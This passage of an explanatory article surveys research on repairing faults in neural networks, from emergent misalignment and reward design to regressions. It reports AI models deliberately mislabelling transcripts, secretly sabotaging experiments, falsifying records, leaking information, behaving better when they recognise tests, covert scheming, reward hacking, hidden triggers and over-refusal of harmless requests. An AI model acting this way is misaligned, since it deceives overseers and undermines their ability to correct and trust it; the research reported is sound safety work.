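- **Deliberate mislabelling.** Claude models that were judging other models' transcripts gave false labels to protect behaviour they considered right.
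- **Coaching a whistleblower.** After managers told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop a safety concern, it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and helped her write a post for outside researchers.

The researchers ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model. The table gives the number of runs in which the failure occurred:

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered openly, without permission | Falsified records | Leaked confidential information |
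|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The last column includes only leaks by the model itself, so it leaves out cases like the coaching of the junior employee. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers adjusted each scenario while testing it on particular models. They adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the zero for Opus 4.5 is somewhat more convincing than the zeros for models they tested less thoroughly.

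The mislabelling experiment was better controlled. A judge model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false answer in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said that a "yes" would do so, it gave the false answer in 3.3%. Since the transcripts were the same, the stated consequence must have influenced the answer. Models from other companies gave false answers much less often, in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases, but the researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Giving Opus 4.8 the option to decline the task reduced its false answers to 16.7% of cases.

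Whether these results show that the repair failed depends on how broadly one describes the fault. Anthropic seems largely to have corrected it if it was a readiness to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but it persists in other forms if it was a readiness to act against the people in charge whenever the model disagrees with them. The broader description seems more useful, since companies want to give agents more authority and can't foresee every disagreement. Even so, the Claude models usually interfered openly in the sabotage scenario, which is less dangerous than interfering secretly.

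Teaching a model to reason about ethics might even encourage it to act on its own conclusions. If so, some of the mislabelling would be a side effect of the repair. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without that training, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models do well on a test partly because they recognise it as one. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it had said it was in a test than when it had said the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for being under evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

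So the 0% partly reflected the test conditions. But 7% is still far below the 79% that Anthropic recorded for the older Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. This is a rough comparison between different models, but it suggests that recognising the test accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

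They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to report any that occur. If the model is unsure whether an action breaks the rules, it must assume the action does. Like the advice dataset, this training teaches principles that should apply in many situations. Different researchers then built the tests independently, using other methods and tasks so that the tests wouldn't resemble the training. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total.

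| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The fall in covert actions, by a factor of about 30, rules out memorising and makes a very narrow pattern unlikely. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, so the fall doesn't prove that the training removed the fault. To find out whether recognising tests affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited their written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the thought that the situation might be a test, and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in real use.

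Deception in realistic chats fell by only a little over half, which is consistent with this worry. These chats resembled what ChatGPT users write and included cases where the model might claim to have finished a task it hadn't. OpenAI warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the chat test uses a different method, and says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

A fault that fades when the model recognises a test is like a heisenbug in written software, except that training can make the problem worse. If developers retrain until the bad behaviour stops appearing, they may get either an honest model or one that hides its dishonesty better, and OpenAI points out that the two look the same from outside. The only remedy it offers is examining the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour, which works only if the reasoning is readable and training hasn't taught the model to disguise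 it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of mistake can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, even though a narrow correction may fail to spread. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't warn about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

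*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, a model asked for ways to make money quickly suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, even though a reward carries much less information about how to behave than a written example does.

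To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal signals before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates these signals into features that people can often interpret. One feature that became more active usually responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the models that training had damaged. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, and that playing a bad one is one way to lower the loss on bad advice. The model then behaves like that character in other situations too.

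*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence about where such features come from. The researchers identified features that caused the misbehaviour in four models with public weights, then searched a million web documents for related text. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits well with the suspicion that Claude's blackmail came partly from fiction about AI.

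The effect is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies from one test question to another. The model's internal signals before the narrow training can partly predict which answers will be misaligned.

Repair can apparently spread just as easily. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, its misbehaviour on the general questions fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps, or about 120 examples. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the misbehaviour to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Data from another subject seems mainly to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, without removing the original fault.

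### Triggers that survive the repair

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such repairs with prompts that resembled the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. Misbehaviour nearly vanished on the standard questions. When a system prompt told the model to write its answers as text in a Python program, misbehaviour returned in 0.41% of answers to the same questions, concentrated in two of the eight. That rate is low, but the original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt.

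The problem was much larger when they mixed the good and bad data from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were bad when it had to use the Python format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the question was about a fishing trip.

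These models behaved well in general but badly on prompts similar to the original examples, so a broad set of ordinary questions would miss the fault. A developer who knows which data caused the trouble should test with cues from that data, such as code formatting or fish, as well as with unfamiliar situations. This is much harder when the bad examples are a small part of a huge dataset and nobody has noticed them. Checking the model's internal features may help in that case. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their behavioural tests detected any change.

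The speed of the repairs is also in dispute. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and then on safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to correct the model, and later training on risky advice did little to change it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the corrected model could misbehave again. The study shows that researchers can mistake the effect of a superficial difference between datasets for a change in the model's character, but it is a small study of one model and doesn't overturn the results for GPT-4o.

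Training can also produce bad behaviour without any bad examples. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Good examples may suppress the cheating for a while, but if the scoring still favours it, further training will make it more likely again. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the scoring favours it.

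## Changing the learning procedure

When more examples don't correct a network, a developer can change how it learns from them. The learning procedure includes the loss, the reward signals, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the order of the training stages. Sometimes the training program contains a coding mistake, which the programmer can repair as in any other code. In other cases the program works as its designers intended, but the objective they chose produces unwanted behaviour, so they have to change the design.

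### Mistakes in the training program

Suppose the program that trains the fog classifier loads photographs with their red and blue values swapped, while the cameras on the road send the colours in the right order. A programmer can correct the faulty line of code in a minute, but the released classifier will not improve until the developer trains it again, because its weights still fit the swapped colours.

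*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (Islam, Pan and colleagues, 2020) collects 667 fixes to deep learning programs, including one that reverses an image's colour order in this way. The most common fix on Stack Overflow was to change the shape of the input data (18.8% of fixes), while on GitHub it was to adapt the program to a new version of a library (17.6%). Changes to the loss function made up only 6.2% of the fixes on Stack Overflow and 3.7% on GitHub, so most of this work is ordinary maintenance.

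Mistakes that crash the program are usually easy to find. *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, a library for building and training networks, and found that 82 (46.9%) crashed the program every time. The researchers also traced 79 bugs that produced an error message, and in all but two the mistake was within a few steps of the line where the program stopped. In one of the exceptions, the program multiplied a label by the logarithm of a predicted probability. After about 8,000 training steps the probability reached 0, which has no logarithm, and the error message pointed to a different line. Adding a tiny constant to the probability fixed the bug.

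Other mistakes leave the program running. One program loaded a network's trained weights and then ran a routine that reset them to random values. The loss had looked normal during training, but the network's predicted video frames were badly blurred. Fixing a mistake like this requires no retraining, because the stored weights were fine. In some cases the network reached good accuracy despite the mistake, and people noticed it only when they read the code.

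The debugging methods for written software are less useful here. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a slice usually contains the whole network, because each layer depends on nearly everything in the one before. A programmer who halts training can read any intermediate number but rarely knows what it should be, so most users watch whether the loss falls and the accuracy rises. Even in 2018, a complete training run usually took days. *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* reports that some programs on one company's shared platform ran for a long time before a coding mistake stopped them.

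Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, argue that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its training program is correct. Their tool, TheDeepChecker, checks before, during and after training whether the program obeys rules that any sound training run should satisfy. They also believe that silent faults greatly outnumber crashes. The split is more even in the TensorFlow figures, but those come from written reports, which tend to miss faults that produce no error message.

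Fixes to training programs often go wrong too. Islam and colleagues read the replies to 100 randomly chosen fixes on Stack Overflow and found that 29 of the fixes had introduced a new bug. In the study of operating systems, a smaller share of fixes were incorrect (14.8% to 24.4%), but forum answers get less testing than a vendor's patches. More than half of the new bugs caused crashes, so users probably found them quickly.

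It isn't always clear whether a fault is in the code or the design. Some developers in the same collection had used a loss meant for two classes on a task with more than two, a mistake that anyone who knows the formula can spot. But the developer has to decide how much an error on a lorry in fog should count compared with an error on a clearly visible one, because no formula gives the answer.

### Weighting groups and adding penalties

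Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a small group of examples has little influence on the result. A developer can change this without collecting any new photographs, by giving each group its own weight in the loss:

```
loss = w_clear * L(clear photographs) + w_fog * L(foggy photographs)
```

If 95% of the photographs are clear, the plain average has w_clear = 0.95 and w_fog = 0.05. An update that lowers the loss on foggy photographs by 0.30 and raises it on clear ones by 0.02 would raise the plain average by 0.004, so training would tend to avoid it. With both weights at 0.5, the same update would lower the weighted average by 0.14, so training would tend to make it. The number λ similarly weighted the failures that a developer added to the old data.

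A stricter method minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that this achieves little on its own in a large network, which can memorise its training examples until every group's loss is close to zero. At that point, the weight given to each group hardly matters. The method worked much better when they also limited memorisation, for example by stopping training early.

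One way to restrain a network is to add a penalty, a term that grows when the network does something the developer wants to discourage:

```
loss = L(data) + c * penalty
```

The penalty is often the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. It can also express a partial specification, such as the rule that adding fog to a picture shouldn't change its label. The penalty then measures how much the outputs for the clear and foggy pictures differ. However, if c is too large, the network can lower its loss by giving every picture the same output. If the fog is thick enough to hide the lorry, the penalty also teaches the network to guess confidently.

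Developers can also change the order of training. In Model Spec Midtraining, which Anthropic summarised in May 2026, developers teach a model the content of its specification before training it to behave accordingly. Anthropic reports that this improves how the later training generalises.

### Reward weights and the drift limit

In reinforcement learning, a developer often adds several scores together, and the weight on each can determine which behaviour gets the highest total. Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a question. Answer A is plain, with a quality score of 0.80 and a style score of 0.2. Answer B is full of imaginary creatures, with a quality score of 0.75 and a style score of 0.9.

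```
reward = quality + w * style

A: 0.80 + 0.2 w
B: 0.75 + 0.9 w
```

B has the higher reward when 0.7w is greater than 0.05, or w is above about 0.071. It is enough for the developer to want a little more style and use a style score that happens to favour creatures, even if nobody prefers them.

If training did nothing but maximise the reward, the chatbot would end up giving B every time as soon as w passed that point. Developers usually prevent such jumps by limiting how far the model can drift from a reference model, typically the version from before reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty for drift from the reward:

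```
maximise   average reward - β * KL(model, reference)
```

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. The number β (beta) sets how much drift costs. With two answers, p is the share of B in the new model and p0 its share in the reference model. The best p is where a small increase in p gains as much reward as it costs in drift:

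```
reward(B) - reward(A) = β * [ ln(p / (1-p)) - ln(p0 / (1-p0)) ]
```

Rearranging gives p/(1−p) = p0/(1−p0) × exp((reward(B) − reward(A))/β). The same calculation for any number of answers gives the general rule:

```
best probability of an answer  is proportional to
    reference probability * exp(reward / β)
```

If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, B's share is 38% at w = 0 and 55% at w = 0.1. The table shows B's share for other settings:

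| | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 8% | 38% | 49% |
| w = 0.1 | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| w = 0.5 | over 99% | 95% | 57% |

When β is small, a tiny difference in reward has a large effect. A large β keeps the model from changing much, so it hardly picks up the creatures but also learns little from the quality score, because the drift limit restricts good and bad changes alike.

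It also preserves whatever faults the reference model has. Suppose the developer notices the creatures, sets w back to 0 and continues training from the model that gives B 55% of the time, using it as the reference. With β = 0.1, B's share falls to 43%, whereas training again from the original model would have brought it to 38%. If nobody notices and each new version serves as the reference for the next, B's share rises to 60% after two rounds at w = 0.1 and to 88% after ten. Real models choose among far more answers and training only approximates the best solution, but their faults can persist and grow in the same way.

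### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this kind. In November 2025, after the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for particular verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

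The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them almost 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

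The prompt explained only part of this. The habit seemed to grow from one model to the next, so the company suspected that training was involved. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Using the same task was important because some subjects might both invite mentions of creatures and earn high scores for other reasons. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

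OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. The company tracked the mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

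OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Both steps were necessary, because models would have kept learning the habit from the old outputs even without the reward.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the standing prompt to suppress it. Changing the reward could not alter what the model had already learned, and restarting such a large training run over a mostly harmless habit would have made little sense. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction,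 for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but incomplete. OpenAI doesn't describe training a model without the reward, and it gives no goblin count for a model trained after the correction. Some other influence could also have raised the mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt at the same time. Still, a reward that favours the creatures within the same task is a much more specific explanation than any alternative. Reward signals can also do more serious harm, as when they helped make GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025.

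### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer knows that the training data encourages a bad habit but can't easily clean the data. In 2025, researchers proposed two methods that induce the habit from outside during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) request the unwanted behaviour in a line added to each training prompt. In one experiment they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the test in the prompt, much like a version of `largest` that returns 9 for one particular list. In the added line, they asked for code that works only on the provided test case and fails on everything else. They left this line out when they used the finished model.

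A simplified calculation suggests why this might work. If the model gives a training answer the probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the gradient pushes up the log-odds of that answer with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives the cheating answer a probability of 5% without the added line, the push has a strength of 0.95. If the line raises the probability to 80%, the strength falls to 0.20. The prompt already accounts for most of the cheating, so training does less to build it into the weights.

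Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

- **Cheating on code.** Even when every training example cheated, two of the four prompts they tried left the model writing more correct solutions than before fine-tuning.
- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost by relying on this pattern.
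- **Agreeing with wrong answers.** Most prompts stating that the user was right, or telling the model to behave as if the user was right, reduced its tendency to confirm wrong answers in mathematics. Many of them slightly reduced its own accuracy.
- **Abusive replies.** Four of five prompts made replies to online posts less abusive than adding a safety instruction only after training did.

Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from changing the prompt between training and use. In four of five comparisons, the prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still worked, which the calculation above doesn't explain. The method is also sensitive to wording, since "Behave as if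 the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The method can also leave the model with a habit that certain prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Daniel Tan and colleagues had earlier found that this reduced misbehaviour on the standard questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the trained model still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including harmless ones. This makes sense if the model has learned to behave badly when it gets certain kinds of instruction.

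Wichers and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar idea in reinforcement learning, with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut its misbehaviour in other situations by 75% to 90%. It still cheated almost every time because cheating still earned reward, but the prompt changed what else it learned from cheating.

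Preventative steering works on the model's internal signals instead of its instructions. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in a study of "persona vectors". They recorded a model's average internal signals when it showed a trait, such as flattery, and when it didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v, which they added to the signals during fine-tuning:

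```
during training:   signal + a * v
in normal use:     signal
```

The added term already pushes the model towards the trait, so training has less need to change the weights in that direction. The researchers tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using data that encouraged malice, flattery or made-up facts. The method limited the growth of these traits, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test less than steering a finished model away from them did. Steering a single layer did not always hold back a trait when the data strongly encouraged it. Both this method and inoculation prompting require the developer to know which trait to expect.

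### Automated researchers and ten kinds of misbehaviour

Choosing among these changes takes many experiments, and language models can now run some of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to run such experiments on ten failures, including deception, flattery, made-up claims, leaks of private information and obeying instructions hidden in documents. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because the study covers only failures that researchers can already measure.

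Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model and shared their results. They could change the training objective, the data and the model's internal signals, but could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Each training run was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate model checked their code before every run.

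The agents tried to improve three to five public tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated

```
gap closed = (score after - score before) / (perfect score - score before)
```

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, not 50%, and no improvement on any one test gives zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

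Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations run with Petri, models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the original models for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Testing on several benchmarks at once was important. When agents worked on hidden instructions using only one benchmark, they closed 70.9% of its gap, but results on two others changed by −11.9% and 2.0%.

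For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea passed the checks with a score above zero. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

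This comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents reported the best of about 150 attempts. The best results were also much closer than the averages suggest. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception was only 20% ahead of the best human one. The study is better evidence that rapid trial and error works than that the agents have better ideas.

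The researchers also tested whether the objective or the data mattered more. They repeated the search on flattery with one small model and restricted what the agents could change:

| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public datasets only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
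| Anything the rules allowed | 26.4% |

Like the drift limit, the KL term compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of itself. The agents could use it to protect existing abilities or to keep answers consistent. In the unrestricted search, the best method steered the copy away from flattery and then trained the model to match it.

The result suggests that changing the objective can achieve things that new data can't. But it comes from one run per row, on a single failure, and the researchers didn't repeat the tests on unseen questions. Another experiment provides evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data, and it couldn't change the training method. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap in Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already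 received some training in good behaviour, which may have made the examples more effective.

### Causes, side effects and slow tests

The argument for changing the learning procedure is that it removes the cause of a failure, whereas new examples only counteract its effects. This is convincing when the fault is in the reward. If OpenAI had added thousands of answers without goblins but left the reward unchanged, reinforcement learning would still have favoured goblins. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with cheating models supports the same conclusion.

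Changing the procedure doesn't always treat the cause. OpenAI could have changed it by keeping the style reward and subtracting points for the word "goblin", but the model might have switched to raccoons. New data does treat the cause when a classifier fails because its training data had no foggy photographs. The developer has to find out where the fault is before choosing what to change, and the comparison of outputs for the same task is a good example of how to do it.

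The more serious difficulty is that a reward or loss affects everything the model learns. Suppose the chatbot also has an answer C, a lively explanation without any creatures, with a quality of 0.78 and a style score of 0.7:

| Answer | w = 0.1 | w = 0 | w = 0.1, minus 0.1 for creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| B, full of creatures | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| C, lively | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

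Removing the style reward ranks B last, but it also ranks C below A, so the chatbot would stop mentioning goblins but also become duller. The penalty keeps C first but covers only the creatures on its list. A developer who wants lively answers would do better to fix the style score so that mentioning creatures no longer raises it, though this takes more work than either of the other changes.

Side effects of this kind also appeared when Chen and colleagues had agents correct ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6, on a scale where 100 means perfect behaviour. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this problem, so the agents would have looked far more successful without a check for it.

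Testing is also slow, because each new reward needs a training run, and random differences between runs can hide a small effect. Wichers and colleagues therefore repeated most of their experiments at least five times, which few companies could afford to do with their largest models. Developers can try changes on small models first. The agents' results give some support for this, since their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each test of a correction would take far longer than their 30-minute training runs.

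## What a correction breaks, and how developers check

When automated agents tried to fix ten failures in one language model, nearly all the versions that researchers rejected had begun to refuse harmless requests. Each newly refused request is a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Regressions are easy to miss in a network because overall accuracy can rise while they accumulate.

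### Counting regressions

Suppose the developer of the fog classifier runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 photographs:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The correction fixed 250 photographs and broke 150, so accuracy rose from 95% to 96%. The regression rate is the share of previously correct cases that the new version gets wrong:

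```
regression rate = 150 / 9,500 = 1.6%
```

A correction that fixed 100 photographs and broke none would also have reached 96%. The two accuracies in this example are consistent with any number of broken photographs from 0 to 400, so they aren't enough to calculate the regression rate. The developer has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

The difference matters to people who have learned when to trust the old version. You et al. give the example of doctors who use a diagnosis system. The doctors know where it tends to go wrong, but they have no reason to doubt it on a kind of case it has always handled well.

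Regressions also matter more as a network becomes more accurate. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so breaking 1% of the right answers offsets fixing 19% of the failures. At 99% accuracy, breaking 1% of the right answers offsets fixing 99% of the failures.

Some regressions would happen even without the correction. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights will disagree on some cases. A developer who retrains from scratch should therefore also retrain once without the new photographs, to see how many cases change.

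### Why networks regress

The main cause is that many inputs share the same weights. In the classifier with two inputs, the update that corrected one of them broke the other. For a small gradient step in a large network, the effect on an old case is roughly

```
change in loss on the old case = - learning rate * (g_old · g_new)
```

Here g_old is the gradient of the loss on the old case and g_new is the gradient on the correction. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The step helps the old case if the total is positive and hurts it if the total is negative.

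Training has usually brought the average gradient over the old data close to zero, so at first a correction helps some old cases roughly as much as it harms others. But the gradients of individual cases aren't zero, and a photograph near the border between "lorry" and "bus" can change from one label to the other. A correction can therefore leave the average loss almost unchanged while replacing some right answers with wrong ones.

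Longer fine-tuning moves the weights further, and average performance on the old data can then get worse too. Researchers call this forgetting. If the old data isn't in the training mix, the loss doesn't penalise it. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. Language models have the same problem. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) cites a study of Llama 2 in which fine-tuning on programming instructions caused more forgetting on general tests than any other setting in the study, and longer training made it worse.

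Parts of a larger system can also depend on each other. The slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" originally referred to this, in a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. If a team changes one input to a model and retrains it, the weights on all the other inputs may change. Changing the training settings or how the team selects data can have the same effect. Other programs may also rely on how the model behaved before the change.

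Suppose a car brakes when the classifier is more than 60% confident that it sees a lorry. The engineers chose 60% because the old classifier was rarely that confident by mistake. The corrected classifier labels more photographs correctly but is more confident about everything, including its mistakes, so the car starts braking for bridges. Tests of the classifier alone would show only an improvement. A programmer could search the code for every function that calls `largest`, but nobody wrote down that the braking rule depends on how confident the old classifier tended to be.

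### Sixteen repair methods under the same rules

The comparison of 16 repair methods by You and colleagues is the broadest measurement of these side effects in image classifiers. An earlier interview study had found that companies weren't using such methods, partly because practitioners feared damage to other properties of their networks. The researchers collected 36 methods but excluded 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt and one that was too old. They ran the rest three times each on five networks, which had from 8 to 249 layers. These are the averages:

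| What the method changes | Failures corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test cases that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network (6 methods) | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons (8 methods) | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Particular layers (2 methods) | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Methods that change the whole network were the only group to raise accuracy on average, but they also broke the most cases. How the layer methods compare is less certain, because there were only two of them and one, REASSURE, worked on just two of the five networks.

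The last column divides by all test cases, so the fog example would score 1.5% on it, not 1.6%. The gap is wider for less accurate networks. Editable Training adds a term to the loss that makes later corrections easier. On a network that was right about 65.5% of the time, it corrected about 36% of the failures, or 12.6% of all test images. It also introduced errors on about 12.4% of all test images, a regression rate of 19%. Accuracy barely changed, although the network had switched between right and wrong on a quarter of the images.

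At the other extreme, GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, broke almost nothing but corrected no failures on four of the five networks. Between these extremes, methods that made larger changes generally corrected more failures but also broke more test cases. I-REPAIR, which retrains the weights that matter most to the failures, broke 4.05% of test cases on average. VERE, which uses a formal analysis of the network to choose its changes, broke 0.06% on the one network where it ran.

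Results declined steeply on larger networks. On the largest, the ImageNet classifier, only nine of the 16 ran without lowering accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne ran successfully but corrected only about 0.3% of the failures. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger networks also had harder tasks. The mistakes left to correct in a network that misreads 2% of handwritten digits are different from those in a network that mislabels 28% of ImageNet photographs.

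Some repairs made networks more robust, and others made them less so. You et al. slightly changed the pixels of test images to try to fool each repaired network, and measured how often this turned a right answer into a wrong one. Apricot cut this rate by about 70% on handwritten digits, to 23%. INNER, which adjusts neurons so that misclassified inputs produce more typical internal signals, raised it to 99.7% on the same task.

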